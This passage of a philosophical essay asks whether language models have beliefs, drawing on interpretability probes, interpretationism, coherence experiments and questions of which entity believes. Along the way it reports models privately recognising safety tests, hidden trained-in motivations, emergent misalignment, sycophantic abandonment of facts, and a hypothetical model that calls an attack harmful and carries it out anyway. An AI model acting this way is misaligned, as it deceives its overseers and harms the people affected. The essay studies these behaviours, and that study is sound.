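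Truth probes are far from providing such a log. Chalmers notes that standard probes test only for propositions the researcher has chosen in advance, and that they do not obviously extend to goals. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes a model's activations using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic used one to find millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that feature, Claude kept mentioning the bridge. But a feature for the bridge is closer to a concept than to a belief. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to detecting propositions by combining probes for names and countries with one that detects which name goes with which country. When a model read a short story, the combined probe could extract from its activations the proposition that Greg lives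 in Italy.

Chalmers argues that researchers can log the attitudes of AI systems even if they have no minds, by using a notion of attitude broad enough to cover thermostats, which represent one temperature and aim at another. A complete log of attitudes in this broad sense would not by itself show that a system had beliefs in the ordinary sense.

### Translating activations into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for explaining a model's activations in whole sentences. It uses three copies of the model. The first processes a text as usual, and the researchers record an activation from it. The second receives this activation and explains it in English, and the third tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction.

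Anthropic applied the method to safety tests of Claude. One test checked whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16% of cases, the explanations suggested that Claude was aware of being tested, although it never said so. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. In another experiment, investigators had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% with other tools.

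However, Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong. One included the false claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Such a claim is easy to check against the text, but a claim about what the model was thinking is much harder to check. The training reward does not rule out false claims, because an explanation with a false detail may still help reconstruct the activation. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

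The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens to explain each activation. Anthropic considers it impractical for explaining every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. The company has still used it to look for signs of misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 before deploying them.

### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

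Interpretationists can reply that evidence from inside a model means little without evidence from its behaviour. Suppose an explanation of Claude's activations reads "Cakes bake at 450°F." Claude might believe this, suppose it for the sake of argument or be working out what a confused user thinks. These cases differ in what the state leads Claude to do. If Claude believes the sentence, it should set an oven to 450°F to bake a cake, but if it has only attributed the mistake to the user, it should correct the user and choose 350°F. Marks and Tegmark's results also depend on behaviour, because they showed that the model used the direction they had found by changing the model's verdicts.

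Behavioural evidence also has limits, because different explanations can fit the same behaviour. Internal evidence can help to choose between them. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, had to look at activations because they had trained their model to behave as though it had always known the false facts.

In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside models partly because there was so little behaviour to study. The models they discussed produced text, did no long-term planning and had few ways of affecting the world. Current agents can edit files, buy things and work on a task for hours. A researcher could implant the false baking temperature in an agent that runs a bakery's ovens. The researcher could then check whether the agent sets the ovens to 450°F, orders parts that can withstand that heat, and changes both decisions when a thermometer shows that the cakes are burning.

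## Attributing beliefs by predicting behaviour

If the bakery agent passed all these checks, interpretationists would say that it believed cakes bake at 450°F, whatever researchers found inside the network. They hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Their view relies almost entirely on the pragmatic half of Stalnaker's account, which says that a belief guides action.

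### Dennett, Davidson and Lewis

Daniel Dennett called his method of prediction the intentional stance. In a passage that *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes, he describes it roughly as follows:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will pursue those goals in the light of those beliefs.

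Suppose a chess program's queen is under attack. An opponent who has never seen the code can predict that the program will move the queen by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat. Dennett counts any system as a believer if we can reliably predict its behaviour this way.

Donald Davidson started from the problem of interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to work out together what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes, and can do so only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) quotes Davidson's claim that "belief is in its nature veridical", because error is possible only against a background of success. If someone said that Madrid was a river in Asia and had been dead since 1900, we would doubt that they had any beliefs about the city.

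David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes. The interpreter should attribute the beliefs that Karl's evidence and upbringing make reasonable, as well as those that explain his actions. Lewis also thought beliefs are inner states with typical causes and effects, so his view is less purely behavioural than Dennett's.

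In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots. On their definition, which Smolin and Wilder quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. For example, ChatGPT would believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain if we could correctly predict its quiz answers, travel plans and corrections by assuming that it is rational, believes this and has certain desires.

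Any such definition has to restrict the beliefs and desires that an interpreter may attribute because, as Bryan Wilder points out in an essay, any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of them. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore let an agent's preferences depend on what it does and on the true state of the world, but not on the evidence it received. Without this restriction, a doctor who prescribed drugs at random would count as perfectly rational, because an interpreter could say that the doctor wanted to prescribe aspirin after reading one file and antibiotics after reading the next.

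### Superficialism and quasi-belief

Interpretationism is a form of what Eric Schwitzgebel calls superficialism in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Superficialists think that what someone believes depends only on facts that are fairly easy to observe, and not on the design of the brain or computer underneath. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes them outgoing, but anyone with the same pattern of behaviour and feelings would be equally extraverted, however their brain worked.

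Schwitzgebel's own version counts conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised, among the surface facts, so a system that never felt anything would be at most a borderline believer. For such systems he proposes "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour and tendencies that can be described in terms of behaviour. A language model has the belief* that Madrid is the capital of Spain if it says so consistently, relies on it in other answers, rarely contradicts it and doesn't abandon it without new evidence.

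In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Claude first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel doubted that models had beliefs* about such matters, but found them very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

Schwitzgebel also describes a nursing robot whose pills someone has secretly moved. The robot goes to the old drawer, tells people the pills are there and, on finding it empty, asks whether anyone moved them. We can explain this behaviour by attributing to the robot a false belief* about where the pills are. This approach allows for error without a theory of optimal conditions or functions, because the false belief* best predicts the robot's route.

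Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that chatbots have quasi-beliefs. A system has the quasi-belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers defines only quasi-belief this way, so he can leave open whether chatbots' quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. People have quasi-beliefs too, so the term does not imply that a system lacks real beliefs. Chalmers accepts that chatbots are too inconsistent to have quasi-beliefs on some topics, but thinks they are consistent enough on many others.

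### Cappelen and Dever's argument from ordinary observation

Cappelen and Dever go much further than Chalmers. They start from what anyone can observe, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They then add that anything that reliably answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions require intentions, and that intentions require goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans.

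They do not rest this argument on functionalism or any other theory of the mind, and they treat the links as reasonable inferences rather than definitions. Their best point is that we learn about other people in the same way. We can conclude that a neighbour knows the way to the station without scanning their brain. Mistakes do not show that a mind is absent either, since small children make things up and give irrelevant answers.

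The starting observation, that ChatGPT answers questions, is easier to dispute than the links. Everyone agrees that ChatGPT produces the word "Paris", but if answering a question is an intentional action, anyone who says that ChatGPT answered has already accepted most of what sceptics deny. We also say that a calculator gives the right answer and that a clock tells the time, without concluding that either knows anything.

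Cappelen and Dever deny that people are speaking loosely or pretending when they say that ChatGPT answers questions. They can also point out that a clock, unlike ChatGPT, cannot plan a weekend in Paris or accept a correction. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how well ChatGPT's abilities fit together. If a model said something was likely and then acted as though it were not, its answers would be weaker evidence of its beliefs.

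### Sixteen answers and one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder measured how well models' answers and choices fit together. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine. The model reads a profile of a patient, with details such as age, weight and history of diabetes. The unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
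- A social game. In Werewolf, players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves among them. The model reads what one player has seen so far, and the unknown fact is whether a certain other player is a werewolf.
- Social science. The model reads the materials of a survey experiment. The unknown fact is whether the average result was higher under one condition than under the other.

For each case, the researchers collected one output from each of sixteen prompts. Three of the prompts asked how likely the unknown fact was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts came in sets of three that presented the same choice in different ways. The table shows one set from the medical domain, with the reasoning of a coherent agent whose degree of belief that the patient has the disease is 0.40.

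| Form of the choice | Instruction | Reasoning at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third | 0.40 is above 0.333, so screen |
| Bet | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | 0.40 × 2 − 0.60 × 1 = 0.20, so accept |
| Costs of error | Missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient | Not screening costs 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 on average and screening costs 0.60, so screen |

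If its degree of belief were 0.30, the same agent would refuse all three. The bet, for instance, would have an expected value of 0.30 × 2 − 0.70 × 1 = −0.10.

Smolin and Wilder cannot observe a model's degree of belief. They suppose that there is one hidden number z for each case, between 0 and 1, and that it affects every decision according to the formula

logit Pr(act) = a + b logit(z)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). They estimate a and b separately for each kind of decision, and b must be positive, so a higher z always makes the model more likely to act. The ratio of a to b fixes the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and b determines how sharply it switches. If the switch comes at one third and z is 0.40, the probability of acting is 0.57 when b is 1, 0.76 when b is 4 and more than 0.99 when b is 20.

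The researchers fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others. They inferred z from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order (guessing would score 0.5).

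Highly capable models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. Weaker models scored much lower, and the likelihood of their decisions rose only loosely with z. The strongest models came close to switching at a fixed value of z.

The predictions also transferred to new settings. The researchers could predict how a capable model would bet after fitting the formula only to the other two forms of choice, or how it would decide in Werewolf after fitting the formula only to medicine and social science. When both the form of choice and the domain were new, the predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. They were considerably less accurate for weaker models, which were often less willing to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet. This reluctance largely disappeared in the strongest models.

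A capable model's numerical estimate was a good predictor by itself, and for the best models it provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder also tried using two hidden numbers per case, but this did not improve the predictions. It would have helped if, for example, one tendency governed what a model said and another governed what it did.

These results are good evidence that one estimate can explain both what a capable model reports and what it chooses. But concordance measures whether predictions are in the right order, so a model can score well and still choose badly. Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 60% and refuses a bet that wins 2 points if the disease is present and loses 1 if it is absent, although the bet is worth 0.8 points on average. If it reliably accepts such bets when its estimate is above 80% and refuses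 them when it is below, its choices are still easy to predict. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities.

The prompts also made coherence easier than it would be in ordinary life. Each one told the model to reason before answering, and most of the decision prompts supplied the payoffs or the threshold. A model told to screen when the probability is above one third only has to estimate the probability and compare it with that threshold. The experiment therefore shows that capable models can use an estimate to serve a goal someone gives them, but not that they have goals of their own.

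### When models say one thing and do another

Other researchers have found larger gaps between models' statements and their behaviour. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared the confidence that models expressed in static tests with their behaviour in interactive settings, including whether the models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. They concluded that models' confidence does not align with their actions.

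*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar problem when models can decline to answer and lose points for mistakes. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when the penalties were high. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model that is 70% confident should decline, because its expected score for answering is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points.

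An interpretationist could explain this by saying that the model believes its answer is 70% likely to be right but has a strong desire to answer anyway, perhaps because post-training rewarded answering. But adding desires in this way could protect any attribution of belief from contrary evidence, so the explanation needs independent support. For instance, one could check whether the model still answers when it would earn points for staying silent.

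To look for information that models use but do not report, Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and then, in a separate context, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a probability of 0.3 and decides to treat 50 of them. If 20 of the treated patients turn out to be ill, compared with 10 of the untreated ones, the decisions contained information about the illness that the reports left out. The researchers found such discrepancies in four medical settings, though the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. A discrepancy like this casts more doubt on the reports than on the beliefs, because the decisions still depended on who was ill.

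Models also break the rules of probability, and Smolin and Wilder cite *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), by Chacha Chen and colleagues, as evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) adds that violations are frequent when researchers collect a model's estimates in separate conversations, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within a single one. In one conversation, a model can see its earlier answers and make later ones fit them. Models also failed to revise their probabilities accurately in response to new evidence when they had no chance to reason first. People break the same rules, as Smolin and Wilder point out, so these failures rule out perfectly rational beliefs but not ordinary human ones.

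Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, used 20-turn conversations to try to talk sixteen models out of five facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The user appealed to friendship, questioned whether a model can know anything and exploited the model's earlier concessions, but offered no evidence about Spain. Every model at some point endorsed a false claim or suspended judgement. Several accepted that Barcelona was the capital after the user told them that friends must trust each other. Some newer models, from February 2026, resisted such appeals but gave in to sceptical arguments about whether their training could give them knowledge.

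This is evidence that the models lack the stability Schwitzgebel requires for belief*, which should change only in response to new evidence. However, the researchers counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in just one of five runs, and they did not test people in the same conversation. After twenty rounds of argument, a tired person might also agree that the capital is Barcelona. To find out whether the model has changed its mind or is only being agreeable, we would need to look at what else it does. When GPT-4o accepted that the Earth was flat, it went on to explain horizons and sunsets accordingly, so the change at least affected its later text. A more informative test would be to ask an agent that has conceded that Barcelona is the capital to arrange a visit to the Spanish parliament. If it booked a train to Madrid, the best interpretation would be that it still believed Madrid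 was the capital and had conceded to please the user.

A model might also say that attacking a software project would be harmful and then attack it anyway. The model could still believe what it said, because believing that an action is harmful deters only agents that want to avoid harm.

### Whether the standard is too easy to meet

ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, turned users' statements into questions by following simple rules. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) observes that one could say ELIZA had a quasi-desire to know more about its users. If even a program this simple can have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, attributing them to current chatbots tells us very little.

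Interpretationists can answer that this attribution predicts ELIZA's behaviour badly. Someone who wanted to know about your mother would stop asking once you had explained, and would use the information later. ELIZA mostly turned your explanation into another question. Dennett gave a similar answer about a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay where it is and believing it is already in the best place. This description is useless because it only predicts that the lectern will not move, which we already knew.

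A medical risk calculator is a harder case. A short program could compute the probability of kidney disease from a patient's age and medical history, then compare it with whatever threshold or payoff the user enters. That single probability would determine all sixteen of its outputs, so the program would do at least as well as GPT-5.6 Terra on the medical part of Smolin and Wilder's test. But few people would say the program believes anything about the patient.

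Wilder accepts that systems can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and requires that we predict them by treating them as at least somewhat rational. The calculator seems to meet this requirement too, but it lacks breadth. It cannot explain its estimate, reconsider it after hearing that the patient's test results were mixed up, or judge who is lying in a game of Werewolf. The strongest models gave coherent answers to descriptions in ordinary English in three unrelated domains, so the evidence of belief is stronger for them than for the calculator. But that evidence comes from the range of their abilities, which the concordance score for a single domain does not measure.

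### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that sensible behaviour, however broad, is not enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length, all written in advance by programmers. After each message from the user, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and produces its next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

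Nobody could build this machine. If there were only ten sensible choices for each word, conversations of 100 words would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A system of realistic size must produce sensible answers in some other way, so its behaviour is good evidence about what is inside it. This does not refute Block, who was arguing about what intelligence is. A committed superficialist can accept that the impossible machine would have beliefs. Schwitzgebel notes that purely behavioural views imply the same about a block of balsa wood that always acted as a believer would.

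A much smaller table could pass Smolin and Wilder's test. Three domains, each with 500 cases and sixteen outputs per case, require only 24,000 answers, which someone could copy from a capable model. The table would get the same scores as the model, including on transfer to new forms of choice and new domains, because those tests measure how well the researchers' formula predicts the outputs. But the table would have no answer for a new patient, whereas the language models had to work out answers to cases that the researchers supplied.

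### What behaviour leaves open about causes

Smolin and Wilder calculated z from a model's outputs. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* explains that representationalists require a certain kind of information-carrying inner state for belief. Smolin and Wilder did not look for such a state, and they leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of state inside the network.

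The sixteen answers are unlikely to agree by accident, but they could agree without anything inside the model corresponding to z, because the patient's profile appears in every prompt and influences them all. A model could use one internal process to estimate probabilities and another to decide on screening, and both might respond to old age and diabetes in much the same way. To test whether one state influences all the answers, researchers could find a state that matches z and alter it, as they have done with truth directions.

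The experiment also gives little evidence about whether z depends on the facts. Concordance compares a model's outputs with one another, so a model with consistently mistaken ideas about kidney disease could score as well as a good doctor. Even an accurate estimate does not straightforwardly meet Stalnaker's causal condition. A model that assigns a probability of 0.40 because a patient is 70 and diabetic is responding to risk factors, which may be present whether or not the patient has the disease. Its state at most indicates the patient's age and medical history, so the causal half of the account would need a further step to explain how the state is about the disease.

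Facts about causes can also matter to interpretationists. Lewis's interpreter considers Karl's evidence and upbringing, and Davidson thought that, in the simplest cases, beliefs are about the things that regularly cause them. Researchers would calculate the same values of z for the identical models trained on Earth and Twin Earth, so they could not tell from z whether a model's "water" beliefs were about H₂O or XYZ.

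## Which entity holds the belief

Suppose a flood has damaged the only bridge into a town. Ana and Ben both want to drive there, and each starts a conversation with the same chatbot, which has no search tool. Ana pastes in a council notice closing the bridge. Ben pastes in a newspaper report, published a week later, that the bridge has reopened. The chatbot tells Ana that the bridge is closed and plans a detour, but it tells Ben that the bridge is open and gives him a route across it.

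Both answers come from the same weights, which were fixed before the flood. If a single entity believes both answers, it contradicts itself. If each answer belongs to a different believer, the two differ only in the information they have, like people who have read different newspapers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that even someone who regards a chatbot's mental states as a useful fiction has to decide which outputs to attribute to the same mind.

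### Five candidates

| Candidate | A belief lasts as long as | It changes when | Who believes what about the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | They support the same answers and actions in every conversation | Developers retrain or edit the model | The model has no belief about it, or has two contradictory ones |
| The deployed system | Its weights, instructions, memory and tools together support the belief | Any of these parts changes, for example when the system saves a note | One system contradicts itself, unless Ana and Ben count as having separate systems |
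| The instance | One run of the model keeps the relevant state | New text or further reasoning alters the state | Ana's instance believes it is closed and Ben's believes it is open, without contradiction |
| The conversation with its memory | Each instance that takes over the conversation keeps the belief | Something in the conversation overturns it | The same as for instances, but a belief can survive a change of model |
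| The character | The model plays a character who has the belief | The character changes its mind or another replaces it | One assistant believes both, or two assistants believe one each |

The weights dispose the model to say "closed" after reading the notice and "open" after reading the report, which need not be a contradiction. Someone who would trust either newspaper does not yet believe both, so it is natural to conclude that the weights hold no belief about the bridge. They more plausibly hold beliefs that show up in every conversation, such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

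In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave a questionnaire about the world to a pretrained Llama model and to its post-trained version. The post-trained model rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. If the weights have beliefs, post-training changed them. In other models, the instruction "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes" also slightly lowered the ratings for how good and safe the world is, but that change lasts only as long as the instruction is in the context.

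### Shanahan on the model and the system

Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a bare model (the architecture and its trained weights) is the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs. A bare model determines which words are likely to follow others. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge, but an encyclopedia also contains knowledge, and nobody thinks Wikipedia literally believes its articles.

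It does make sense to ask whether the whole system built on a model has beliefs. Shanahan argues that a simple question-answering program has none, because a believer must be able to update its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. He finds talk of belief more compelling for systems that consult outside sources, but warns that they remain very different from people, who learn language in a world they share with other speakers.

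Shanahan's argument from prediction is weaker than his argument from updating. Training a model to predict words may give it internal states that track capital cities, as Othello-GPT's states track the board. But nothing Ana pastes into a conversation changes the model's weights, so the weights cannot respond to her evidence. The system can respond to it. For example, if Ana uploaded a photograph of cars crossing the bridge, the system could withdraw its answer and cancel the detour.

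### Conversations as believers

Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to conversation threads. He wants an entity that produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, forms a unified system and has coherent quasi-beliefs that match the ones it appears to have. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts. Hardware is also a poor candidate because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single processor may handle many users' conversations at once.

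These problems are a reason to identify the entity with a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computation happens. But some services switch models partway through a conversation. One model might tell Ana that the bridge is closed and another might plan her detour. Chalmers therefore identifies the entity with a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. He compares such entities to the characters in *Severance*, a television series about office workers who cannot remember their home lives at work, or their work at home.

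The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no such entity exists. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for anyone to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks the attention mechanism. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that later steps use. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers with 8 sets of stored vectors each, the step after 100 tokens can draw on

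8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate connections to earlier tokens. Some of them carry plans. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and guided the words that led up to it.

A different model cannot use these stored vectors, so it has to process the transcript again and might plan to end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models contains two minds, so they prefer instances to threads.

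Their argument works better for plans than for the belief about the bridge. The plan to write "rabbit" was not in the transcript, but the council notice is, so a new model that reads the notice will probably reach the same conclusion. A representationalist can call this a new belief with the same content, and Chalmers can call it one belief that survived the switch, but both will predict that Ana's detour still avoids the bridge.

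### Whether anyone behind the character believes anything

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest that a chatbot plays a character who has beliefs. They describe the model as a simulator that can produce countless characters but has no beliefs or goals of its own, so a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might say that France are the champions. They say it is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, rather than making an honest mistake.

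They support this account with the game of twenty questions, in which a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. If a user asks a chatbot to reveal its object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, because it never chose one. They think it likewise never commits to one character. They add that a chatbot could easily commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue, as many current models could do in their reasoning.

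The answer about the bridge is different because the notice determines it. If Ana regenerates the reply ten times and reads each time that the bridge is closed, the chatbot is not making up its answer the way it did in the game.

Chalmers rejects the comparison with acting. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes his remark that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, replied with the example of a model continuing a transcript in which John F. Kennedy says when he was born. It seems odd to say the model realizes Kennedy, and it produces the assistant's lines in much the same way.

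One difference could be whether the model treats the character's claims as true. An actor who plays Hamlet does not believe that his uncle killed his father. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for a similar gap in models playing Charles Darwin and other historical figures. They took false claims that the person would have accepted, such as that an invisible aether transmits light, and scored them with a truth probe on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. They also had the model make each claim, then told it that many experts disagreed.

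Instructions to play a character changed what the models said but barely changed the probe's scores. The table shows what further training did to a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| On the character's values, outlook and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
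| On harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different claims, including denials of historical atrocities. It illustrates emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious on many topics. The model in the first row often withdrew Darwin's errors while still speaking as Darwin, but it defended true claims from his era 64.9% of the time, so it was not simply giving in to every challenge. The deeper kinds of training are harder to describe as acting, because they changed both the probe's scores and what the model did with the claims.

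In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger changes without any training. They gave Google's Gemma 3 a prewritten conversation in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, and the internal direction that had separated true answers from false ones now ranked false answers above true ones. On general science questions, the direction still worked and Gemma's accuracy was 95%.

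In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction flipped each time Gemma switched sides. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role play rather than changes of belief. That seems right for the argument, since a believer should change its mind in response to evidence, not whenever the speaker changes. It is less clear why instructions to play Darwin had so little effect on the probes, because the two studies used different models, topics and probes.

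The role-play account is most convincing when a model's internal states represent a claim as false while its character asserts it. There is no sign of this in Ana's case. The weights contain nothing about the flood, and the assistant uses the notice both to answer her and to plan the route.

### Personas as believers

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers find one by comparing the model's activations when it shows the trait with those when it suppresses it. Pushing the activations along this direction strengthens the trait in almost any context. In a study by Christina Lu and colleagues, models played 275 roles, from librarian to ghost. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The most important dimension was how much a role resembled the ordinary assistant.

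Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a few regions of this space correspond to stable personas. Candidates are the assistant, the malicious character that appears in emergent misalignment, and "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users think they have found in a chatbot. Darwin is not a stable persona in this sense, since a model can play him while its persona is still the assistant. The evidence that these regions have clear boundaries is still limited.

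In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave a model a conversation that had led it to talk like Aura. They altered the stored vectors from the model's earlier messages but left the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered version always called itself a language model. The persona apparently lasts partly because the model attends to its past activations.

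Beckmann and Butlin develop two views from this research. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active, so Ana and Ben talk to two assistants, each with a consistent belief. But if Ana's conversation drifts towards Aura, the assistant's mind ends and a new one begins, with access to everything the assistant had worked out. Beckmann and Butlin admit that this is a drawback. Phineas Gage's personality changed greatly after an iron rod passed through his brain in 1848, but he kept his memories and most people regard him as the same man. Aura would presumably also tell Ana to avoid the bridge, so a change of persona is a poor reason to say that one belief about the bridge has ended and another has begun.

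On the model-persona view, the same assistant is present in every conversation with a given model, so it believes both that the bridge is closed and that the bridge is open. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case and compare the mind to a trunk with many branches. They think two branches disagreeing is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. This removes the contradiction, but predicting Ana's route still requires knowing what her branch believes.

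Even if Ana and Ben both recognise the chatbot's style, they may not have talked to the same believer. Loi (2026) argues in *This Is So Claude!* that the same character can have different bearers and that a bearer can lose its character. For example, a human parodist or another model can write in Claude's manner, and a single conversation can continue after that manner has disappeared.

### What happens when reasoning branches

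Smolin and Wilder tested how much beliefs vary between instances that start from the same evidence. They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases from each of their three domains. For each case, a model reasoned five separate times about an unknown fact, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. The researchers then continued each stretch of reasoning several times and asked for a probability. Because software picks tokens partly at random, both the reasoning and the final answers could differ.

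They measured how far answers from the same branch resembled each other with the ratio

variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

A ratio of 1 would mean that the shared reasoning determined the answer, and 0 would mean that it made no difference. The ratio was typically about 0.5, so shared reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case.

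Smolin and Wilder also used a model's stated probabilities in one branch to predict its choices in another, and its choices to predict its stated probabilities. These predictions were still useful, but predictions within the same branch were generally better, sometimes by a lot. Someone who knows the model can therefore predict a good deal about a new instance, but can usually predict more after reading that instance's reasoning.

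The ratio describes variation within a case, and that variation could be small. If every answer fell between 0.38 and 0.42, the ratio could still be 0.5, although all the instances would practically agree. A ratio of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half of each belief belongs to the weights and half to the instance. The branches also received no new evidence, so they resemble one person thinking through a problem on several occasions. Ana's and Ben's instances have a better reason to disagree, because they read different documents.

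### Which candidates the evidence reaches

Whether a chatbot can meet Stalnaker's causal condition, which requires a state to occur because of the fact it is about, depends partly on which entity counts as the believer. The fact about Spain's capital can affect the chatbot's states in every conversation because of training, but the bridge's closure can affect them only in Ana's conversation, because she pasted in the notice.

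The weights would be the same whether the bridge was open or closed, so they cannot meet the condition for a belief about it. An instance can meet the condition for both facts, because its activations depend on both the weights and the context. Training still matters to the belief about the bridge because it enabled the model to read a notice, much as the driver's eyesight lets her read a fuel gauge.

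This also affects theories based on function. Training may have given a state the function of tracking Spain's capital, but no state in the model has a history of tracking this bridge. A teleosemanticist could reply that training selected a general mechanism for picking up facts from the context. A state that this mechanism produces could represent a newly closed bridge, just as a frog's detector can represent a fly that no earlier frog has met.

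Attributing beliefs to the instance or the thread also explains error most naturally. If the newspaper is right, Ana's instance has a false belief because its evidence is out of date, and Ben's has a true one. If Ana then pastes in the newspaper report, her instance can revise that belief.

The two beliefs also fail the integration condition for belonging to a single system, because no process compares the notice with the report. If engineers added a memory that both conversations could read, the chatbot could detect that the report was newer and tell Ana that the bridge had reopened. The deployed system would then be a much better candidate for being a single believer.

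## What assertion requires and what chatbots satisfy

When the chatbot tells Ana that the bridge is closed, she will probably take this as a claim and plan her journey around it. Whether the chatbot has asserted anything depends on what assertion is, and is a separate question from whether it believes what it told her, since liars assert things they do not believe.

### Five accounts of assertion

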